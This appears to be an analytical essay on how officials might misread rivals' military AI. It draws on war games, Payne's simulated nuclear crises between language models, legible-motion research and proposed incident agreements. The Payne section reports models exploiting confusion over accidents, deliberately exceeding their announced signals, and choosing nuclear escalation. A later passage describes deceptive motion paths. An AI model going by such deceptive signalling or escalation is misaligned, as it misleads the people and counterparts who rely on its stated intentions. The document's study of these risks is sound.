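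*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which forces included AI and autonomous systems. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment, presumably because a rival can't count on a person to hold back a machine that acts alone. The automated nuclear threats that Schwartz and Horowitz studied rely on the same idea.

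This tells us that people want to use a machine's settings as a signal, but not that a rival would notice or believe it.

The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation in the game. If each machine takes five seconds to answer the other, the two can make 60 moves in the five minutes it might take to brief a commander. Keating's Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) repeats Scharre's comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes, then recovered it in less than an hour.

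This can happen without anyone misjudging anyone's intentions, because each program can follow its rules correctly and still push the other one further. RAND's result is therefore a reason to worry about fast machines, but it offers little support for the fifth premise, which is about what officials assume when they have time to think.

RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a warship turns away to calm a crisis, the rival's software may classify the turn only as a move to a better firing position. The report is exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios.

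### Not knowing how much AI a rival uses

CSIS ran a more controlled experiment in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. All played as Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty ally called Orange State. Purple State, another nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. Both nuclear powers could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The researchers invented the countries to keep opinions about China or the United States out of the game.

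The players were randomly assigned to two groups, which received the same information except about Purple's AI. One group received an estimate of how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how far it had built AI into its decision-making. Neither group knew that Purple was following a script and would escalate regardless of what the players did.

| Round | Purple's move | Players who knew Purple's AI level | Players who did not |
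|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A crisis with Orange | More very mild measures | More mid-level measures and more diplomacy |
| 2 | Missile strikes on an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers | Preferred to disrupt Purple's decision-making | Preferred to hit Purple's weapons |
| 3 | Widespread strikes, including on Green's satellites, radars and airfields | Limited strikes | A stronger conventional attack |

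Only the difference in how hard the players hit back in the third round was statistically significant.

In the first round, each player chose three measures from a list of 24, graded by severity from 1 to 6. The average severity did not differ significantly between the groups. Players who knew Purple's AI level chose ten measures of the mildest grade, compared with four in the other group. They expected Purple's AI to notice even a weak signal. Players who did not know the level chose more measures of grade 3 (23 against 14) to test what Purple could do and how determined it was.

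The players' discussions are better evidence on the fifth premise than these counts. Players who knew Purple's AI level disagreed about whether its first moves were hostile. Those who did not know the level wanted more direct and indirect contact with Purple, and suggested moving ships and aircraft away from it. At this stage, contrary to the premise, uncertainty about the rival's machines made experienced people more eager to talk.

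Both groups also wanted more surveillance of Purple to understand its machines, but they worried that Purple's warning software might mistake this for preparation for an attack. Some players answered that such software would rarely predict war, because it would have been trained on data in which surveillance is common and war is rare. If they were right, the software would be more likely to miss a real attack than to raise a false alarm.

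By the third round, Purple had clearly attacked, and everyone regarded it as hostile. The players who did not know its AI level argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant hitting hard enough to discourage Purple from going further. They chose more force even though they had read Purple's act correctly, and they did not expect a greater risk of nuclear war than the other group did. Waiting looks riskier when players don't know how quickly a rival can follow up an attack, and this alone could explain the choice.

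With 14 or 15 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference. If half of one group made a certain choice, about 95 per cent of the other would have to make it for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent with the same reliability would require about 390 people in each group. The lack of a significant difference in the first round is therefore weak evidence that the groups did not differ.

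The significant result in the third round also warrants caution, because CSIS reported six comparisons between the groups. If the groups did not differ and the tests were independent, at least one of the six would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold about a quarter of the time. CSIS called for more participants, more of them from outside the United States, and versions of the game in which the rival has no AI or has more AI than the players' side.

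### Blaming a rival for its machine's mistake

CSIS tested what officials do when they know little about a rival's AI. Other experiments test how people respond when they are told that the AI has made a mistake. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. This result matches the finding that Just Security cites.

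Both versions described an accident, so mistaking the deaths for a deliberate attack does not explain the difference between the groups. The fifth premise assumes that officials respond badly because they misjudge what happened, but these experts were more willing to retaliate when they learned that a machine was involved. If they wanted to punish the rival for delegating, as Just Security suggests, they were not making the attribution error, because the rival did decide to use the machine.

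A government also has fewer ways to make amends for a machine's mistake than for a person's. After its missile landed in Pakistan, India dismissed three air force officers. A government whose software made a mistake could withdraw the software, but it might have no obvious person to hold responsible.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found an effect in the other direction. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If a warship's own software identified an approaching drone as hostile, officers who think like these experts might hesitate to act on the warning because they distrust AI. If the drone then killed sailors by accident, the same distrust could make them quicker to demand retaliation than they would be after a human mistake.

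People seem much less upset when they lose only a machine. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which some groups of national security professionals faced the loss of a drone and others the loss of a crewed aircraft. According to a summary by The Forge, an Australian defence website, participants retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone. This eases one worry about shooting down a drone whose purpose is unclear, since its owner may accept the loss. But this restraint could also encourage governments to send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and the other side would then face more approaches that are hard to interpret.

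Keating took part in a war game in which the players were on the side that owns the AI. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran it in Washington in autumn 2025, with congressional staff and China specialists among the players. They played senior Chinese officers in a crisis over Taiwan set in May 2026. American, Australian and Japanese forces were exercising nearby, and a Chinese militia had already fired on an American helicopter. The Chinese naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region.

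The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. If its errors were independent, it would probably make at least one in its first 14 decisions. Keating's group switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of its crew. American politicians called for revenge, and the United States moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

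The game's designers scripted the American response, so it is not evidence of how real officials would read such an attack. The players also had no rival machine to interpret, since the one that misfired was their own. Every group kept a person in the loop however dangerous the crisis became, which suggests that officials are reluctant to give up control.

That precaution could make the accident harder to explain. An American official who knew that the system needed a human order would have good reason to think someone had given one. Promising to keep a person in charge of every shot reassures a rival, but it also makes a later claim of malfunction less believable.

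Stephen Herzog, a specialist on nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute, gave Keating an example much closer to move 37. Suppose the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed missile from hundreds or thousands of miles away, and the launch fails. Battle-management software then assigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is a good move if the software's only goal is to destroy the target. But a Chinese officer who sees a missile rise from the sea nearby might think it could be nuclear, and would have seconds instead of minutes to decide.

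The submarine's launch would make sense to the officer once someone explained it, but the explanation would come too late. Herzog offered this as a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of what the officer would assume. Researchers could present the manoeuvre to real officers, with and without telling them that software had chosen it.

### Language models as crisis managers

An officer with seconds to decide might ask another machine what the launch means. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne studied how AI systems interpret a rival in a simulated nuclear crisis. He used three language models, which learn mainly from large amounts of human text: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented superpowers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

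Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns. On each turn, both models first assessed the situation and the rival's honesty. They then forecast the rival's next move and chose a signal announcing what they intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. They chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first.

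The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne had ranked from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). They saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne also built accidents into the games. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into one that was one to three steps more aggressive. The model whose action changed was informed of the accident, but its rival was shown only the resulting action. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, so models often had to interpret a rival's unintended action.

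Payne writes that misinterpretation of accidents was the clearest example of confusion in the games. But in the passages he quotes, models reason about their own accidents and how a rival would interpret them. Claude hoped its rival would take its accident as "part of a calculated escalation strategy". GPT-5.2 saw one of its accidents as a chance to look dangerously unpredictable. Neither passage shows a rival mistaking an accident for a deliberate move, although that mistake would have been easy to make.

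The two models also planned to exploit the confusion instead of clearing it up. If governments did the same, officials would have less reason to believe a rival that truthfully reported an accident.

Rivals could often have reasonably assumed that an accident was deliberate. Suppose accidents affect ten of a model's 100 nuclear-level actions. If the model deliberately exceeds its signal in 60 per cent of the other 90, its rival sees 54 deliberate excesses and ten accidental ones, so only 16 per cent of the excesses are accidents. If the model deliberately exceeds its signal in only 5 per cent of the 90, the rival sees an average of 4.5 deliberate excesses, and about 69 per cent of all the excesses are accidents. A rival should therefore give a player the benefit of the doubt only if that player's actions usually match its signals.

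At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled, and at the highest levels 60 per cent were. A rival that assumed Claude had exceeded its signals on purpose would usually have been right.

### Taking a strategy for a lack of control

GPT-5.2 made the opposite judgement about Claude. It attributed the gap between Claude's signals and actions to "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 lost that game decisively. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency and could not imagine a rival choosing to go further than it had announced.

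This is close to assuming a malfunction in the premise's sense, and it was falsely reassuring if Claude's excesses were deliberate.

However, the quotation Payne uses to show that Claude had a strategy is weaker evidence than he suggests. In it, Claude explains why it escalated beyond what it expected its rival to do, not why it went beyond what it had announced. The pattern itself is better evidence, because accidents affected at most 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions, far too few to explain why Claude went beyond its announcements in 60 to 70 per cent of them. An unplanned habit could still explain the pattern, but whether Claude planned it would hardly matter for predicting its next move.

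Another passage in Payne's study shows a model assuming hostility. When a rival's signals did not match its actions, the model considered two explanations, "deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and assumed deception. It had not ruled out poor impulse control, but chose the explanation that seemed safer to prepare for. Both assumptions in the fifth premise therefore appear in these games, although a few quotations can't show how common either was.

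Models sometimes considered that a rival might be frightened rather than aggressive, but this did not always lead to restraint. In a game against Gemini, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for preparations to strike first, and it de-escalated. In a game against its own copy, Claude again recognised the danger of a spiral of escalation but launched a large nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere.

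### Forecasts that were wrong in both directions

The models' forecasts give a better idea of how they usually misread each other. If they tended to assume hostility, they would have forecast more aggression than their rivals showed. In the table, the average error measures how far off the forecasts were, regardless of direction. The average lean is positive when rivals were more aggressive than forecast and negative when they were less aggressive.

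| Model | Average error in games without a deadline | Average lean | Average miss when it underestimated a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | −6 | 172 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | +43 | 135 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | −55 | 179 points |

On Payne's scale, major conventional operations score 80 and nuclear posturing 175, so GPT-5.2's average error was about as large as the gap between them.

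Only Gemini clearly overestimated its opponents' aggression. Claude's errors almost cancelled out, and GPT-5.2 repeatedly underestimated aggression. The three models had the same rules and the same kinds of scenario, so the direction of the error depended on the model. The choice of model could therefore determine whether an official who used one to interpret a rival was falsely alarmed or falsely reassured.

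In games with a deadline, the worst prediction errors all came from rivals wrongly predicting that GPT-5.2 would stay restrained, because it had been so restrained until then.

| Scenario | Forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Contest over resources, turn 15 | Claude expected major conventional operations (80) | First use of nuclear weapons (450) |
| Military standoff, turn 11 | Claude expected a nuclear demonstration (250) | A threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) |
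| Survival of the regime, turn 19 | Gemini expected an all-out conventional effort | An expanded nuclear campaign (725) |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 | Gemini expected a nuclear threat | A final nuclear warning (950) |

In the standoff, Claude was close to winning with two turns left to play. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude's forecast was 600 points too low, and GPT-5.2 won immediately. A single error this large can have little effect on an average. A model that forecast 19 turns perfectly and missed the twentieth by 600 points would have an average error of only 30 points.

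In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat. In that game and the one about the regime's survival, an accident then turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war. Both games ended there, so Gemini could not assess whether GPT-5.2 had intended that outcome.

GPT-5.2's past restraint, like a patrol drone's peacetime record, was a poor guide to its behaviour once conditions changed. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one.

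Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions where he could see what the rival did next, and rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of them. No model chose any of the eight concession options during the tournament, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence. Misreading could explain this, but so could the rules, which gave territory to the more aggressive side. A model that correctly recognised an accident could still lose territory by not retaliating. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare responses to accidents with responses to deliberate actions of the same size, in a game that does not reward escalation.

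### How far these models can stand in for people or for a self-play system

Payne sometimes calls a game between two copies of a model "self-play", but the models did not learn from those games. They had already been trained on human writing and then on people's preferences. Their output discussed credibility, reputation and escalation ladders in terms a student of strategy would recognise. Training only against simulated opponents would give a system no reason to describe a crisis this way, or to describe it at all.

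The list of actions also removed the hardest part of interpreting a rival, which is recognising what kind of act it has taken. When GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat, Claude received a label identifying it as one. The warship's captain sees a vessel turn and has to decide what kind of act that is before asking why the rival did it. A player choosing from Payne's list could surprise its rival by how far it escalated, but could not invent a manoeuvre like move 37.

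The models may also be poor substitutes for human officials. Payne cites an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's war games, told Keating that popular chatbots behaved much like Payne's models in her games. Other researchers have found that suitable instructions can make models less likely to escalate.

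Nobody knows exactly what produces the aggression, which is part of the difficulty. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), whose full title includes the answer "We Don't Know", describes a war game with AI players in which two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, have a long and bitter border dispute. The aggression could come from the texts a model learned from, its later training, its instructions or the rules of the game. Without knowing which, researchers can't tell whether it would appear in a real military system.

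An essay in War on the Rocks objects more broadly that the data from a war game are "fundamentally, human data". Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they may never put into words, and researchers learn from watching them reason as well as from their decisions. On this view, researchers could run thousands of games between language models and learn a great deal about the models, but much less about how an official would interpret a rival's drone.

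Payne says such war games are useful only if researchers first check where the models reason like people and where they don't. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may misread their rivals in other ways.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from a British defence think tank, agrees that abstract games between language models reveal little about real escalation. The article instead describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, then setting it problems such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, to explore possibilities rather than predict what will happen. This should make the model reason more like American planners, but it would also leave the model relying on human precedents, which are least helpful when a rival's machine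 does something no human commander has tried.

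## Making a machine's behaviour readable to a rival

The government that deploys a machine can do more to prevent misreadings than the rival officials observing it. It can train the machine to move in ways that reveal its goal, agree on rules with its rival in advance, or explain a manoeuvre by telephone. The argument's sixth premise is that no available measure solves the problem, so a single measure that worked well enough would defeat the argument.

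### Showing the goal early

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish predictable robot movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if it matches what observers expect once they know the goal, and legible if observers who don't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

The movement people expect from a robot may not be the one that reveals its goal soonest. Suppose two objects are 10 centimetres apart, and a robot has to pick up the one on the right. Its hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. Anyone who knew the goal would expect the hand to go straight to the object, but at first a straight path looks much the same for either object. If the hand swings out to the right, observers can tell sooner which object it is going for, even though nobody would have expected the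 swing.

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Observers therefore doubt a goal if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. If efficiency simply means a short path, then

probability of a goal ∝ initial probability × e^(−detour)

The detour for a goal is the distance covered so far, plus the shortest distance left to that goal, minus the shortest distance to it from the start. Suppose both objects are equally likely at first and the detour is in centimetres. When the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward on the straight path, the detour is zero for the right-hand object and 0.4 for the left-hand one, so an observer would give the right-hand object a 60 per cent chance. If the hand has also swung 6 centimetres to the right by then, the detours are 1.4 and 3.3, and the chance rises to 87 per cent. The swing makes the whole reach only 1.4 centimetres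 longer.

A path's legibility score is the average probability that an observer would assign to the true goal during the movement, with early moments counting for more. Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts from the expected path and gradually bends it to raise this score. These changes produce the exaggerated swing, which no one programmed in.

In their first experiment, people watched a video of a dot, a robot or a person reaching for one of two objects, and stopped it when they knew which one. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, they averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones. The effect was small, but Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, also found that people worked more fluently with a robot that moved legibly.

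Knowing what people expect of an unfamiliar machine was harder. Viewers did not find the straight path more predictable for HERB, a two-armed robot. The researchers asked five other people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A warship's crew might disagree as much about the efficient path for a vessel they had never seen.

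Exaggeration also stopped helping after a certain point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the robot's goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that it was heading for neither object. A machine that exaggerates its movements too much can therefore look faulty or seem to have some other plan.

The patrol vessel could have used a moderate version of this by aiming from the start for a point a kilometre behind the warship's stern, instead of heading straight for the ship. Had the warship been stationary, this course would have pointed 14 degrees clear of it and lengthened a four-kilometre run by about 3 per cent, or 12 seconds. The captain would still have had to notice the difference on radar. Earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything, as Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in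 *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, where they adapt the calculation to what an observer can see from one place.

### Staying close to human play

Legible motion changes how a machine carries out a plan. A government could also influence which plans the machine learns in the first place. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this for the version of Diplomacy in which players cannot send messages. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Their program, Diplodocus, then improved through self-play, but its training objective included a penalty:

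expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large if the program often chooses moves to which the imitation network assigns very low probability. λ sets the weight given to this distance. Suppose people choose a natural move 10,000 times as often as an odd one. The table shows how much better the odd move must be before the program chooses it as often as the natural one.

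| λ | Advantage the odd move needs, in expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 9.2 points |
| 0.001 | 0.9 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 points |

When Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves, it draws a λ for each player at random from these four values. It chooses its own move with the smallest λ, except on the first turn, when it uses larger ones. During a game, the penalty therefore does little to stop Diplodocus from making odd moves and mainly keeps its predictions of other people's moves realistic. However, the moves it considers come from a network trained with the penalty, and the smallest λ used to train the version called Diplodocus-High was 0.01.

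The researchers tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
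| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training to beat an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of three or four points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. Its lead over DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Staying close to human play made the program stronger here because it needed other players' help.

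The penalty could make a program weaker in a duel, because an opponent without it would take every small advantage that the program passed up. How much weaker depends on the position. KataGo rated other moves about as good as move 37, so a penalised AlphaGo could have played one of them and lost almost nothing. In the chess position where AlphaZero withdrew its queen to its own back row, no other plan kept White's advantage, so a program with a strong penalty could have lost that advantage.

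Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played. All three said they would most like to cooperate with one of the two versions of Diplodocus, but they disagreed about which. Although Diplodocus-Low was trained on human habits, one expert called its play "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The expert who admired it found its reasons for changing alliances quite predictable, and noted that an opponent might exploit this.

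A navy that wanted to copy this method would need records of how crews behave. It has plenty from routine patrols but very few from crises, so the imitation network's predictions would mostly be guesswork in the situations that matter most. But a vessel that behaved as the navy's crews do on ordinary days would at least follow habits the rival had watched for years.

### Rules of the road for machines

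Governments can also agree on rules for how their machines behave, as they have long done for ships. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required their ships to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when spying, and it forbade mock attacks. The two navies also shared a set of special signals that let captains announce their purpose, such as "I am engaged in oceanographic operations".

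A later set of rules, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, dates from 2014. Twenty-one countries have joined it, including the United States and China, whose navies practised it together that December.

Such rules don't stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships that were passing through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

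He and Scharre had proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Governments would agree on how such systems should behave near each other, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and set up a hotline for incidents. They stress that outsiders can observe a drone's behaviour even though they can't read its code. Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt whoever broke it. Refusing to take prisoners, for example, encourages the enemy to fight to the death.

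A government could also announce a rule alone, for example that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If both sides followed this rule, neither's machines would start a fight unless one mistook something harmless for an attack.

Work on the proposal is at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. At a workshop that followed, one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

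A simple limit could nevertheless make a large difference. Suppose again that officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival wants an incident, and that the rival's software makes alarming close approaches in 30 per cent of encounters if the rival wants one and 20 per cent if it doesn't. In 1,000 encounters, 180 close approaches would be harmless. Suppose the two navies then agree on a minimum distance. A peaceful government programs the limit into its vessels, which break it in only 1 per cent of encounters, through faults, while a hostile government ignores it. Harmless close approaches would fall from 180 to nine.

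Those nine would look more hostile, however, because peaceful vessels would hardly ever come close. A close approach would now raise the officials' estimate of hostile intent to 77 per cent rather than 14. The rule therefore prevents most false alarms but makes the remaining ones more dangerous. A government whose vessel malfunctioned would need a way to explain the approach quickly.

### Markings and costly signals

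Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio broadcasts, so that others know how much the software controls. A captain would then know whether to interpret another vessel's turn as a sailor's decision or a machine's. But a navy could steer a vessel by remote control, mark it as autonomous and blame the software for a deliberate approach. An honest marking could also mislead, since a vessel may have several operating modes. CNAS notes that even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing.

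*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* asks how "fakeable" a signal is, meaning how easily someone can send it without doing what it stands for. That paper (2023) deals with AI developers, but the question applies equally to navies. Costly signals are harder to fake. In *Decoding Intentions*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals about AI into four kinds:

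| Kind | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly in future | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some later | Investing in models that people can interpret |

Even a government with hostile plans would pay for test facilities, because thorough testing also produces machines that fight better. Building them may show that a government is careful, but not that it is peaceful. Continuing checks are more convincing because the government has to keep letting others look. The warship's captain could not use any of the four to work out what a particular turn meant, though officials in the capital could use them to help decide whether to believe a later claim of malfunction.

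Even a sincere signal, such as the autonomy settings in RAND's war game, fails if the rival doesn't understand it. CSET recommends including costly signals in exercises and talks with competitors, where officials can find out how the other side interprets them.

### A line for AI incidents

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for explaining such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. On 25 September 2026 the White House said they had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but used the term AI incidents, although Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue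 and incident channel*, reports that the two presidents had agreed on the new name.

The governments also set up regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected them to meet by November.

The two statements on the channel do not define "incident", name the offices that will answer, or set a time for a reply. They also do not mention military systems, so the term could cover anything from a drone's close approach to a cyberattack by a company's AI agent.

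Success depends mainly on the rivals already having a habit of talking, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, but reportedly nobody used it when an Indian missile crossed the border.

A hotline between capitals would probably be too slow to help the captain, who has about six minutes before the vessel arrives, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when the government is deciding whether to retaliate. The most useful explanation would include something the other side could check. If the vessel's owners said it had turned because a cargo ship was about to block its radar, the Americans or the Chinese could look for the cargo ship in their own records. But the owners could explain this only if they had designed the software to record what it was tracking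 and why it turned.

### Surprise and deception

Militaries have good reasons not to make their machines readable. An enemy who understands a machine can prepare for it, and one who trusts it can be caught off guard. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. In the reaching example, the hand could swing 6 centimetres to the left before going to the right-hand object. Early in the movement, an observer would be 87 per cent sure of the wrong object, and the detour would add only 3.3 centimetres to the path. A patrol vessel could likewise aim behind a warship's stern until the last minute, then turn to ram the ship.

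A minimum distance is much harder to abuse. At 20 knots, a vessel two kilometres from a warship needs more than three minutes to reach it, whatever the vessel's software is planning. The captain doesn't have to trust or understand the vessel, because its position limits what it can do. If it comes closer than the minimum, the captain gets a real warning, which a legible path could only appear to give. The distance would have to be much larger for a vessel with missiles, and navies might then reject the rule because they could no longer follow each other's ships.

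*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists what determines whether such agreements are feasible: how clear the restraint is, whether countries can comply and verify that others do, and how many countries have to join. A minimum distance does well on all three because it is a single number, radar can check it, and two navies can adopt it without anyone else. A promise to train machines on human behaviour is less clear and harder to check.

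Rules are also more likely to last if they require militaries to give up little that they need in war. In the First World War, submarines could obey the old rules for stopping merchant ships only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and those rules collapsed. Bright lights and radio broadcasts would likewise make a drone easier to sink, so navies would switch them off once fighting began. They could still be useful before then. A navy can tell its rival how its vessels will pass in peacetime without revealing its combat tactics.

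Disclosure is a more serious obstacle because, as Horowitz points out, sharing information about AI systems may reveal what they can do or help a rival make its own systems more reliable, and therefore more effective. Governments will more readily accept a rule about where a drone may go than one that requires them to explain how the drone works. Horowitz also expects an incidents agreement to work best in peacetime, partly because outsiders can never be certain how autonomous a system is.

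A government can adopt some measures without trusting its rival, because it would want them anyway. A navy's commanders have to know roughly what their vessel will do, which is a reason to keep its routine behaviour familiar and to record its decisions. CNAS similarly argues that if a state wants people to control its nuclear launches for its own benefit, it doesn't have to verify first that others do the same.

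A government planning to start a war can still benefit from cheating. It can abandon any promise on the day it attacks, which is a reason to choose limits that leave rivals enough time to react. Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, adds that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, and easier still when no rules govern it.

Rules also cannot remove all doubt about intent. Forty uncrewed vessels could form a ring around a warship, each just outside the agreed minimum distance of two kilometres. The captain would have three minutes' warning if they closed in, but would still have to guess why they had formed the ring.
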